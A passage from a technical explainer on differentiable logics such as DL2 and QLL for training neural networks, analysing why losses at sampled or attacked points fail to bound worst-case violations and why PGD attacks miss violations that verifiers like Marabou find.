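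| QLL paper: Exactly-One, dice, ε = 4/255 | Baseline | 25.6 ± 7.2 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 88.2 | 5.6 ± 3.0 | 19.4 |
| | DL2 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 90.3 | 6.5 ± 6.7 | 86.8 |
| | Gödel | 85.8 ± 4.5 | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 86.8 | 10.3 ± 2.1 | 82.9 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 92.2 ± 5.2 | 5.9 ± 6.2 | 86.0 | 8.1 ± 3.1 | 86.3 |
| | Product | 92.2 ± 3.1 | 3.4 ± 3.4 | 86.3 | 10.3 ± 2.9 | 88.8 |
| | Yager | 91.2 ± 6.7 | 3.4 ± 3.1 | 90.2 | 6.4 ± 0.8 | 87.8 |

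## Why does a small loss at sampled points not bound the worst case?

When the QLL study tested DL2 on strong classification robustness for MNIST, the loss was zero, its lowest possible value, at essentially every point the attack returned. Marabou still found violations for nearly half of the images.

Training evaluates a numerical loss at a few points, whereas the property requires a formula to be true throughout the region. Of these two differences, the choice of points is the main reason a small loss does not bound the worst case.

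### A spike between the samples

A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Let x range from 0 to 1, let the property be f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x, and let three ReLUs produce the output

$$f(x) = 200\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.495) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.505)\big]$$

The output is 0 except in a triangular spike of width 0.01, which rises from 0 at x = 0.495 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 0.505.

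DL2's loss for this property is max(0, f(x) − 0.5), which is positive only on the upper half of the spike, a stretch 0.005 wide, or 0.5% of the interval. The loss forms a triangle of height 0.5 there, so its mean over the whole interval is ½ × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.00125. The worst loss is 0.5, which is 400 times the mean. A random input misses the violation with probability 0.995, so 100 independent random inputs all miss it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61.

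Narrowing the spike without lowering it makes the mismatch as large as one likes:

| Total width of spike | Steepest slope | Share of inputs in violation | Mean DL2 loss | Worst DL2 loss | Chance that 100 random samples all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 5% | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.00125 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.000125 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 0.005% | 0.0000125 | 0.5 | 99.5% |

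For a spike of width w, the mean loss is w/8, which tends to zero as w does, while the worst loss stays at 0.5. So no positive threshold on the mean loss, however small, bounds the worst loss unless something else rules out narrow spikes.

A small mean loss does limit the share of points with a large loss. By Markov's inequality, the share with a loss above t is at most the mean divided by t. For the spike of width 0.01, at most 0.00125/0.25 = 0.5% of inputs can have a loss above 0.25, and the true share is 0.25%. That may be enough when inputs arrive at random, but the property must hold for every input.

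DL2's loss is continuous and never negative, so if its true mean over a region were exactly zero, the loss would be zero everywhere in that region and the property would hold there. But training only uses the average over sampled points, which is zero whenever the samples miss every violation.

With QLL, even the sign of the mean loss is not a reliable guide to whether the property holds everywhere. QLL gives the comparison f(x) ≤ 0.5 the value f(x) − 0.5, which is negative wherever f(x) is below 0.5, so the many inputs that satisfy the property cancel out the few that violate it. The spike network has a mean QLL loss of −0.495, almost the same as that of a network that outputs 0 everywhere.

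A violation has to be narrow to escape random sampling in one dimension, but not in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. If the violations fill a box half as wide as the input region in every coordinate, the box takes up only (1/2)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the region's volume, and no feasible number of random samples would be likely to hit it. The loss doesn't have to be steep either. At ε = 0.1 the region is 0.2 wide and the box is 0.1 wide, so a loss that climbs from 0 at the edge of the box to 0.5 at its centre has a slope of only 10.

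### How many samples would amount to a proof?

Samples can support a proof if something limits how fast the loss changes between them. Let ℓ(x) be the loss as a function of the input, and suppose that it has Lipschitz constant L, which means that

$$|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_\infty$$

for any two inputs in the region. The distance on the right is the largest change in any single coordinate. Suppose also that every point of the region lies within r of one of the samples x₁, …, xₙ. The loss at any point can then exceed the loss at the nearest sample by at most L·r, so

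$$\max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} \ell(x) \;\le\; \max_i \ell(x_i) + L\,r$$

DL2's loss alone is not enough to prove a property with this inequality. If the loss is zero at every sample, the right-hand side is still L·r, so the inequality allows violations of up to that size between samples. A proof needs a loss that also measures the margin by which the property holds. If f(x) − 0.5 is at most −L·r at every sample, it is at most 0 everywhere.

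In the one-input example, suppose an engineer knows that the slope of f never exceeds 200 and measures an output of 0 at 200 evenly spaced inputs, from 0.0025 to 0.9975. Every input is within 0.0025 of a sample, so f is at most 0 + 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5 everywhere, and the property holds. The spike network would fail this test, because at least one sample would lie within 0.0025 of the peak, where the output is at least 0.5. The 200 points succeed where 100 random ones would probably fail, partly because they leave no large gaps and partly because the engineer knows the slope bound L.

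The cost grows quickly with the number of inputs. A sample covers a small box of width 2r, and the region has width 2ε, so a grid needs ε/r points along each coordinate and

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^{m}$$

points in m dimensions. With ε/r = 100, that is 10¹⁰ points for five inputs. A computer that evaluated a million points a second would need just under three hours. Six inputs, as in the drone controller, would take more than eleven days. For an MNIST image with ε/r = 2, the coarsest grid worth the name, the count is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

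Even that grid would probably be too coarse. If a unit adds up 784 pixels, each with a modest weight of 0.25, and every pixel increases by the same amount, the unit's output increases by 196 times that amount. With L = 196 and ε = 0.1, halving the radius to r = 0.05 still gives L·r = 9.8, so the network would have to satisfy the property by a margin of 9.8 at every sample.

Finding L is itself hard, because L must bound the network's slope at every input. Measuring slopes at samples only shows that L is at least as large as the steepest slope found. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer, calculated from its weights, gives a guaranteed upper bound, but it tends to be loose. For the spike network, the first layer has weights of 1 and the output layer has weights of 200, −400 and 200, so the product is 1 × 800 = 800, four times the real slope. Overestimating L by a factor of 4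 multiplies the size of the grid by 4ᵐ, which is 1,024 for five inputs. Training for a Lipschitz property, as Flinkow and colleagues did with the drone, doesn't establish L either, because training enforces that property only at the points PGD finds.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved that the number of training samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy at every input, rather than on average, grows exponentially with both the depth of the network and the number of input variables. The result holds under very general assumptions and for any training algorithm, when the unknown function may be any ReLU network of a given architecture and the learner sees it only through samples. Two networks can agree at every sample yet differ by a spike between samples, which illustrates the difficulty.

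The theorem is about learning an unknown function, so it does not directly give the number of samples needed to check one property of a finished network. It also does not rule out verification, because a verifier can read the weights. The spike network is piecewise linear, so it reaches its maximum where two pieces meet or at an end of the interval. From the weights, the verifier can work out that the pieces meet at 0.495, 0.5 and 0.505. Evaluating the network at those three inputs and at 0 and 1 finds the violation, however narrow the spike. Larger networks have far too many pieces to check every point where they meet.

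### Attacked points give only a lower bound

The input x_att that PGD returns is only one point of the region, so for a network with weights θ,

$$\ell_\theta(x_{\text{att}}) \;\le\; \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} \ell_\theta(x)$$

Training lowers the left-hand side of this inequality, the loss at the sampled points. This does not bound the right-hand side, the maximum loss, which is the quantity in the formal training objective. A guarantee would require lowering a guaranteed upper bound on that maximum, as some training methods do.

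The attack's shortfall is the difference between the maximum loss and the attacked loss. The attacked loss can fall because the maximum has fallen or because the shortfall has grown, and the training curve looks the same in both cases.

The shortfall can grow if training moves the spike away from the sampled input. Suppose training can adjust only the spike's height, which starts at 1, and its position, which starts at 0.5. A weak search returns the input 0.501, where the output is 0.8 and the DL2 loss is therefore 0.3. At that input, the loss changes by 0.8 per unit of height and by 200 per unit of position. Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the loss, so the spike moves far more than it shrinks. Once it has moved 0.0015 to the left, the output at 0.501 is 0.5 and the loss there is zero, but the height has fallen by less than 0.00001. The worst loss in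 the interval is still 0.5, and it now occurs at 0.4985.

The next search can climb to the peak and find the violation again if it starts on the side of the spike, but it has no slope to follow if it starts on the flat part. Real networks have thousands of weights that each affect many inputs, so a violation may not move as neatly as this one. The calculation proves only that the attacked loss can fall while the maximum stays the same.

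The objective then averages the attacked losses over the training data, so it can again be small even if one region has a large loss. If 999 regions have a DL2 loss of zero and one has a loss of 0.5, the average is 0.0005. Even with a perfect attack, a small average is therefore weak evidence that every region satisfies the property.

#### Training inputs and test inputs

The training objective uses regions around training inputs, whereas verification uses regions around test inputs. Even a proof that the loss is zero throughout every training region would not show that it is zero in the test regions, unless the training regions covered them. On MNIST, the two sets of regions seldom overlap, because two boxes of radius 0.1 overlap only if the images at their centers differ by at most 0.2 in every pixel. Moving a pen stroke one pixel to the left usually changes some pixel by more than that.

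Some properties avoid this problem because their region does not depend on any data point. Flinkow and colleagues cite the ten ACAS Xu benchmark properties, which set fixed limits on sensor readings such as velocity, distance and angle to the other aircraft. Training and verification can then use the same region, and only the search within it is incomplete.

In the QLL study, Flinkow and colleagues computed both constraint security and verified satisfaction on test images. Unfamiliar images could lower either score, so the change from training to test images does not explain the gap between them. The gap must come from the difference between searching a region for violations and checking all of it.

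### Is the loss reliable at a single point?

Replacing a formula with a number can cause errors even at a sampled point. Their severity depends on the logic used and on whether the formula contains "and" or "or".

A DL2 loss of zero at a point means that the property holds there, but a small positive loss is harder to interpret. DL2 adds the losses of the parts of an "and", so a total of 0.01 means that no part fails by more than 0.01. For an "or", it multiplies them, and the product can be misleadingly small. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the ACAS Xu requirement not to advise "clear of conflict" amounts to advising one of four turns, which is an "or" with four parts. If each part fails by 0.1, the DL2 loss is only 0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

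Fuzzy logics can assign 1, the value for complete truth, to a formula that is false in ordinary two-valued logic. Affeldt and colleagues list Łukasiewicz logic as inadequate relative to two-valued logic, and DL2 as adequate. For example, Łukasiewicz logic's stronger form of "or" adds the two truth values and caps the sum at 1, so two parts that are each half true, and therefore both false in the ordinary sense, combine to 1.

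For QLL's smooth connectives, the error limit of (log 2)/p for two parts becomes (log n)/p for n parts. An exact "or" takes the smallest of the losses a₁, …, aₙ. In the smooth version, the sum of the terms e^(−p·aᵢ) is at least as large as its largest term, e^(−p·min aᵢ), and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms gives

$$\min_i a_i - \frac{\log n}{p} \;\le\; -\frac{1}{p}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-p a_i} \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

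The smooth "or" is therefore never higher than the exact one, and since lower means truer, its error can make a false statement count as true. At p = 5, the value used in the QLL experiments, two parts that each fail by 0.1 have a combined loss of −0.039, which counts as true. The same happens with any two equal violations smaller than (log 2)/5, about 0.139.

For "and", where the exact version takes the largest loss, the same argument gives

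$$\max_i a_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{p a_i} \;\le\; \max_i a_i + \frac{\log n}{p}$$

If the smooth value is zero or less, every part is zero or less, so the formula holds. The smooth "and" can reject a true formula, but it can accept a false one only if one of its parts is in error.

Classification robustness on MNIST shows how strict this can be. The formula joins nine comparisons, one for each rival class. If the true class leads every rival by the same margin, the loss at p = 5 stays positive until the margin exceeds (log 9)/5, about 0.44, even though any lead at all satisfies the property. In the QLL paper, the formula as written also compares the true class with itself, which adds a part whose value is always 0. The loss then becomes

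$$\frac{1}{p}\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{p\,(f(x)_i - f(x)_c)}\Big)$$

This loss is positive for every input, so its sign doesn't show whether the true class scores highest. But if the loss is below (log 2)/p, the sum must be less than 1, so every rival must score lower than the true class. At p = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

Formulas that mix "and" and "or" need a correction only for the "or"s. The dice property Exactly-One is an "and" of six parts, each an "or" of two. At p = 5, the loss for each "or" can be too low by at most 0.139, and the surrounding "and" adds no error in that direction. A loss of −0.139 or less therefore proves that the formula holds at that point. In practice, judging a single point doesn't require the correction, because evaluating the original formula there takes no longer than evaluating the loss.

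These errors cannot be the main cause of the gaps in the QLL study. Constraint security measures whether the property itself holds at the attacked point, so a misleading loss can do harm only by misdirecting the training or the attack. The gaps are also large in cases without smooth connectives, such as DL2 on strong classification robustness and Gödel logic (whose "and" is an exact minimum) on classification robustness.

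### Does any theorem link the loss to the property?

Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved a bound from QLL's loss at test time to satisfaction of the exact property. Their proof that the loss agrees with the formula covers only the limit of infinite p. A bound would let an engineer infer from a low test loss that the property holds, which would take far less computation than running a verifier. They call the lack of one the biggest theoretical limitation of their work, because it leaves QLL's experimental results without an adequate explanation.

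Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) seem at first to fill this gap in a companion paper, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, which announces the first quantitative adequacy theorem for a differentiable logic. (Two of them, Matteo Capucci and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, also worked on the QLL experiments.) They consider DL2's guarantee of little use because a loss is never exactly zero in practice. That is fair for an average over a dataset, but DL2's loss at a single point is often exactly zero, as it was at the attacked MNIST images. Their stronger objection is that a theorem about zero loss does not explain why reducing a loss from, say, 3 to 2 should count as progress.

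Their answer is a logic in which proofs have degrees. Ordinarily a formula either has a proof or has none. In their calculus, each proof has a numerical strength, and the provability of a formula is the greatest strength among its proofs. The network's outputs at one input x enter the calculus as axioms whose strengths depend on those outputs. The theorem then states that, for a formula φ with loss ℓ(x),

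$$\text{provability of } \varphi \text{ at } x \;=\; e^{-\ell(x)}$$

Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies φ as e^(−ℓ(x)), so by definition it rises as the loss falls. The substantial result is that their proof calculus, which they built from separate rules, gives the same number. Every value of the loss thus has a logical meaning. A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, a loss of 2 to about 0.14, and a loss of −1 to about 2.7.

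The theorem applies to each input separately, so it doesn't bound the worst case. A different input has different outputs, which supply different axioms, and the theorem doesn't connect the two sets of axioms. Capucci and colleagues state that their logic handles "for every" only over finite sets, and that a quantifier over all images in a continuous region "lies beyond the scope of the current theory". They leave that quantifier to the adversarial search, so the guarantee still depends on whether PGD finds the worst point.

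They also derive an easily misread two-valued result, which counts a formula as satisfied whenever its provability is greater than 0. But provability, e^(−ℓ(x)), is greater than 0 for every finite loss, so a formula with a loss of 2 would count as satisfied even if it is plainly violated. Under the usual meaning of truth, a formula is satisfied when its provability is at least 1, or equivalently when its loss is at most 0. Even with this threshold, the smooth "or" can accept a false formula. In the earlier example, two parts with provability 0.905 each combine to 1.04 at p = 5.

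Capucci and colleagues would prefer to give up yes-or-no verdicts. They compare two nearly identical functions, one just inside the permitted limit and one just outside it, and argue that it is unreasonable to pass one and fail the other. A graded verdict might well be more useful to an engineer, who could accept a violation of 0.001 and reject one of 0.5. But it would still have to describe the largest violation in the region, which is 0.5 for the spike network regardless of the loss at the sampled points.

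Their next step is to add quantifiers to the logic. They point out that the training objective already contains two, a maximum over the region and an average over the data, which they treat as the hard and soft ends of one family. They envisage soft versions of "for every" that integrate over a probability distribution. The natural candidate replaces the sum in the smooth "and" with an average over the region:

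$$\frac{1}{p}\log\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{p\,\ell(x)}\big]$$

An average can never exceed the maximum, so this quantity, unlike the smooth "and", can count a violated property as true. For the spike network, with ℓ(x) = f(x) − 0.5, it is about −0.45 at p = 5, which would count as true. It rises to 0.12 at p = 20 and 0.41 at p = 100, and approaches the true worst case of 0.5 as p grows. These figures come from an exact integral. With 100 random samples, there is a 61% chance that all of them miss the violation, and the estimate would then be zero or less for every p.

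## Why do attacks miss violations that exist?

When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the DL2 networks they had trained for strong classification robustness on MNIST, they found no violation for any test image. They then attacked the same networks, on the same images and within the same radius, but searched for inputs that increased QLL's loss instead of DL2's. This attack found violations for 37.3% of the images, so the first attack had missed violations that existed.

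### One search, step by step

PGD repeats one small calculation. Amir and co-authors write out the algorithm in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024). In the common version that uses only the sign of the gradient, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(x_t))\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, α is the step size, and "clip" moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge.

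Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.30 in the original picture and ε is 0.1, so its brightness may range from 0.20 to 0.40. A random start puts it at 0.37. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, a step of 0.05 takes its brightness to 0.42, and clipping returns it to 0.40. All the other pixels move at the same time. The search ends after a fixed number of steps, and each restart repeats it from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any restart reaches a point where the property fails.

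The search depends entirely on the gradient. For the property f(x) ≤ 5, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell = \ell'\big(f(x)-5\big)\cdot\nabla_x f(x)$$

The factor ℓ′ is the slope of the loss, and ∇f describes how the network's output changes with each pixel. If either is zero, the search does not move, whatever the step size.

### A loss without a slope

DL2's loss for f(x) ≤ 5 is max(0, f(x) − 5), a function that engineers know as ReLU. Its slope is zero wherever the property holds. As a remedy, Flinkow and Monahan proposed replacing it with softplus, a smooth curve that never becomes quite flat:

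$$\mathrm{softplus}(a-b) = \log\big(1+e^{a-b}\big)$$

| f(x) | Property f(x) ≤ 5 | DL2 loss | DL2 slope | Softplus loss | Softplus slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | holds | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4.9 | holds | 0 | 0 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 7 | fails | 2 | 1 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

The softplus slope is small at f(x) = 3, but this doesn't affect a search that uses only the gradient's sign, because every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step. The drawback of softplus is that the loss is positive even where the property holds. QLL uses a − b, which has a slope of 1 everywhere and is negative where the comparison holds by a margin.

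DL2's loss is never negative and is zero wherever the formula holds, so every satisfying point is a minimum, whether the formula is a single comparison or combines several with "and" and "or". If PGD starts at a satisfying point, it has no gradient to follow and never moves. It therefore finds a violation only if its random starting point is already one, which makes it no better than random sampling.

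On the one-input network with a spike 0.01 wide, the chance that at least one of 30 random restarts lands on the spike is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.26. With QLL's loss, a search that lands anywhere on the spike can climb to the top in small steps. With DL2's loss, it has to land on the upper half, where the property already fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 0.14. Changing the loss doesn't help a search that starts outside the spike, because the network's output is flat there, so ∇f is zero.

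Fuzzy logics have a similar flat region. They express a comparison as an implication, and Flinkow and colleagues point out that the gradient of each fuzzy implication vanishes as soon as the comparison holds. In Łukasiewicz logic, "a implies b" has the value min(1 − a + b, 1). Let a be the score of a rival class and b the score of the true class, both scaled between 0 and 1. If b is 0.7, the value is 1 whether a is 0.2 or 0.6, so the loss is the same even though the rival's score is much closer to the true class's score in the second case.

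### The same networks, a different attack

Flinkow and colleagues attacked each network twice, once with its own logic's loss and once with QLL's, so that an uninformative loss could not make a network look secure. The table compares both results with the share of random samples that satisfied the property. The last column gives the fraction of the gap that disappears when the attack uses QLL's loss. All figures are percentages.

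| Property and data | Logic | Random samples | Attack with own loss | Attack with QLL loss | Part of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 ± 19.5 | 49 |
| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 39.4 ± 16.0 | 71 |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 61.8 ± 7.8 | 55 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 79 |
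| Classification robustness, MNIST | Gödel | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | almost 100 |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 7.8 ± 3.9 | 87 |
| Not-Both, dice | DL2 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 65.0 ± 12.1 | 38 |
| Not-Both, dice | Gödel | 96.8 | 95.0 | 55.3 ± 7.1 | 48 |
| Exactly-One, dice | DL2 | 93.8 | 90.0 | 34.1 ± 13.4 | 64 |
| Exactly-One, dice | Gödel | 94.1 | 85.8 | 24.5 ± 9.5 | 74 |

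The loss the attack was designed to increase accounted for a large part of every gap in the table, and for nearly all of the gap with Gödel logic on classification robustness.

Attacks using a network's own loss did little better than random sampling, as expected of a search that can't leave its starting point. AutoPGD, the variant used here, adjusts its step size during the search, but no step size helps when the gradient is zero. In three of the seven DL2 rows, the two scores are the same. Where the attack did better, some of the difference must come from using more than one random start per image. For Łukasiewicz logic on Not-Both, the attack score was even slightly higher than the random-sample score (97.4% against 96.8%).

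The explanation fits DL2 on all of these properties. It is less complete for the fuzzy logics on the dice, because the dice formulas use "and", "or" and "not" rather than implications, and these connectives have their own weaknesses. Gödel's "and" is a minimum, so only the least satisfied part affects the gradient. The "and"s of Łukasiewicz and Yager logic have flat regions.

Attacking every network with the same loss also makes the comparison with the baseline fairer. On Not-Both, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks both scored 55.3% under the QLL attack and the baseline scored 56.5%, so the apparent advantage of the two logics came from a weak attack. On classification robustness for MNIST, the four fuzzy logics scored at most 0.3% and the baseline scored 0.0%. DL2 kept an advantage on some properties. It scored 62.7% on strong classification robustness for MNIST, compared with 19.3% for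 the baseline, and 61.8% on clothing and footwear, compared with 35.8%.

Each violation that the attack finds is real, even when DL2 is judged with a loss that its competitors designed. A biased choice of loss could only have made the attack miss violations.

The weak attack also hurt training, because the same kind of search supplied the training inputs. If a DL2 network already satisfied the property at most random points, training provided almost no information about the points where it didn't.

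### What the QLL attack still misses

The attack based on QLL also misses violations, even though QLL's loss never goes flat. The clearest case is the networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained with QLL on Exactly-One. The QLL attack found no violation for 49.7 ± 15.3% of the dice images, which means it found one for 50.3%. Marabou proved the property for 14.7 ± 10.3% of the images and left 5.9 ± 5.4% undecided, so it refuted the property for the remaining 79.4%. The attack therefore missed violations for about 29% of the images.

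Like DL2's results on the dice, these percentages are consistent with five training runs over all 68 test images, or 340 cases. If so, 169 cases survived the attack, and Marabou proved the property in 50 cases, refuted it in 270 and left 20 undecided. The attack had missed at least 99 of the 270 violations.

The 29% estimate assumes that Marabou, like the attack, checked all 68 images in each run, which the paper doesn't confirm. If Marabou checked only some of them, the estimate could be several points too high or too low.

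The attack's random starts make little difference by comparison. The paper also reports a score of 51.5% for the QLL networks' "own" loss, which is again QLL's loss. The two results differ by about six cases out of 340.

For DL2 on Not-Both, the QLL attack missed even more. It broke 35.0% of the cases while Marabou refuted 82.1%, so the attack missed violations in at least 47% of cases. On strong classification robustness, the same calculation gives only about 9% for MNIST and 6% for Fashion-MNIST. On classification robustness for MNIST, the QLL attack broke 76.9% of the images for the DL2 networks, more than the 63.2% that Marabou refuted. Unless the difference comes from the choice of images, the attack must have found violations in some cases where Marabou ran out of time.

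The dice properties may be harder to attack because of their form. Suppose the classifier reports a face when its score is above zero. To violate Not-Both, the search must raise the score of a hidden face above zero while keeping the score of the opposite, visible face above zero. If the changes that raise one score lower the other, the search can stop at a point where no small step improves the loss. It might have succeeded with a different pair of faces, but the smooth "and" gives most weight to the pair that is closest to a violation at that moment. The search can violate Exactly-One more easily, by pushing the score of one visible face below zero. That would explain why the QLL attack broke the baseline on 74.4% of cases for Exactly-One and only 43.5% for Not-Both.

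STL's loss, like QLL's, doesn't go flat where the property holds, but attacks that use it still miss violations. Networks trained with STL's loss for clothing and footwear scored 99.8% when attacked with that loss and 58.3% when attacked with QLL's. Flinkow and colleagues found that the gradient of STL's "and" often points in a quite different direction from that of an exact maximum, so an attack that follows it may spend its steps on comparisons that are far from failing. This can't be the full explanation, though. A setting called ν makes STL's "and" approach the exact maximum as it increases, but raising it from 1 to 10 left the scores almost unchanged, at 99.8% and 56.1%.

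### When the network's own gradient misleads

The problems so far come from the loss, but the other factor, ∇f, can also mislead the search. In gradient masking, the network appears robust because its gradient is a poor guide to violations that still exist. Training against a gradient-based attack can cause this, because training rewards any change that makes the attack fail.

One test for masking is to run attacks that don't use the network's gradient. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks? (2018)* describes two such attacks. One trains a "student" network to imitate the classifier, attacks the student and tries the resulting inputs on the original. The other estimates the gradient numerically by comparing the classifier's scores at nearby inputs. An attack that uses the exact gradient has more information, so it should do better than either. If it does worse, the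 gradient is probably misleading. In the paper's experiments it did better, and the paper concludes that masking is unlikely to explain the measured robustness.

For networks trained with a logical loss, the numerical check has to use the network's scores rather than DL2's loss. That loss is zero wherever the property holds, so a gradient estimated from nearby points that satisfy the property would be zero, like the exact gradient, and wouldn't guide the attack.

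Logit pairing, a family of training methods that push a network to give similar scores to pairs of images, is a well-known example of training that can fool gradient-based attacks. Mosbach and colleagues examined it in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2019). Flinkow and colleagues cite that paper among their reasons for choosing the AutoPGD attack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020.

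### Which failures can more steps and restarts repair?

Some searches fail because they don't move far enough. Twenty steps of ε/100 can move a pixel by at most a fifth of ε, while the region is 2ε wide, so the search can't reach a violation on the far side. More steps or longer ones solve this, but steps can also be too long. A search that starts on the side of the 0.01-wide spike and takes a step of 0.02 jumps over the peak and lands on the flat part, where it stops. Smaller steps prevent this, provided there are enough of them.

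In a 2024 paper, Amir and co-authors measured how taking more steps affects an attack. They studied pairs of networks from Aurora, a system that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and searched for the input on which the two networks disagreed most. A verifier found the maximum disagreement for each of 120 pairs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step, found the same maximum for 70 pairs, while PGD, which repeats the step, found it for 104. The paper suggests starting each search at the centre of the region, so random restarts might have found the maximum for some of the remaining 16.

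The attacks did worse when the search also had to satisfy conditions on the networks' outputs. In two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the group used a version of PGD that penalizes breaking those conditions. It matched the verifier on 56 of 120 pairs in the pole task and 38 of 120 in the car task, where it also produced no usable answer for 47 pairs.

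Restarts help when the search stops at a local maximum, a point that is higher than its surroundings but lower than the worst case. For example, suppose the property is f(x) ≤ 0.5 and the network's output has a broad hill of height 0.4 and a narrower one of height 1. A search that starts on the broad hill climbs to 0.4 and stops, however many steps it has. If the narrower hill covers a fifth of the interval, one random start lands on it with probability 0.2, ten starts with probability 0.89 and 30 starts with probability 0.999. Landing on the spike with probability 0.95 takes 299 restarts.

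With DL2's loss, extra attack steps don't help and each restart only adds another random sample, so in hundreds of dimensions any practical number of restarts may be too few to find a violation.

An earlier study by Amir and co-authors, *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022), gives an idea of how many violations weak attacks can miss on ordinary networks. They took pairs of small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, and ran 108,000 searches for a changed picture that both members of a pair would misclassify. The searches covered six radii from 0.01 to 0.06.

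| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack 1 | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| Gradient attack 2 | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| Gradient attack 3 | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
| Marabou | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

The strongest attack found about two thirds of the violations that Marabou found on Fashion-MNIST, but only a third on MNIST. The group built all three attacks from FGSM and a repeated version of it, so we can't tell from these figures how AutoPGD with many restarts would have done. Each attack typically took a few seconds, whereas Marabou had up to two hours for each search.

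### Violations planted to survive attack

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks built to contain violations that very strong attacks can't find. If a verifier reports a proof of a property that the researchers know to be false, it must contain a bug.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random inputs with 10 to 75 coordinates and two classes. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted one violation near a corner of the box around each. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify the planted points. The other part was adversarial training, which removed the violations that PGD could find. The two parts worked against each other. Training on a new attacked point often broke the network at points handled correctly in earlier rounds, much as the spike in the one-input example moves away from the sampled input. They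 therefore trained on the attacked points of the last 300 rounds together.

They also stopped increasing the wrong class's lead at the planted point once it reached 0.01, because a larger lead made the violation easier to find. A network's output changes continuously, so a large violation has slopes around it that a search can follow, while a slight one can occupy a tiny area. In two of the networks, they measured the average distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified input. It was 0.00026 for a region of radius 0.5 and 0.00073 for a region of radius 0.2.

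After training, they attacked every region with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted violations. PGD alone could take up to five million steps per input, compared with 40 in the QLL study's attacks on MNIST.

The researchers deliberately kept these violations in place, so the 206 survivors cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary training hides violations. They do show that a long search that finds no violation does not prove there are none, even when inputs have only ten coordinates.

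With a limit of 100 seconds, the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested didn't find most of the planted violations either, and three of them reported some false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a faulty assumption about average-pooling layers, which the developers have since corrected. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for networks with tanh functions and for vision transformers, and the cause remains unknown. The annual competition for verifiers has since adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that any reported proof probably indicates a bug, because every case in the 2025 edition contained a violation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the next edition added a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

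Such bugs are unlikely to have affected the results in the QLL study. Its networks contain only convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs, and no tool returned a false proof for the SoundnessBench networks built from just those parts. A false proof would also have raised verified satisfaction and made the gap look smaller than it was. The refuted cases rely less on the verifier being correct, because each comes with a counterexample.

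## How much of the gap is unfinished proof?

When Flinkow and colleagues verified their DL2 networks for strong classification robustness on MNIST, Marabou left 29.2% of the images undecided. Some of those images may have violations that the search had not reached. For others, the property may hold throughout the region but take Marabou more than 30 seconds to prove.

### A true property that simple bounds cannot prove

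A network with one input shows how a proof can fail even though the property is true. Let x range from −1 to 1, let the property be f(x) ≤ 1.5, and let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

For x below 0, the second ReLU is zero and the output is x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. For x above 0, the output is (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

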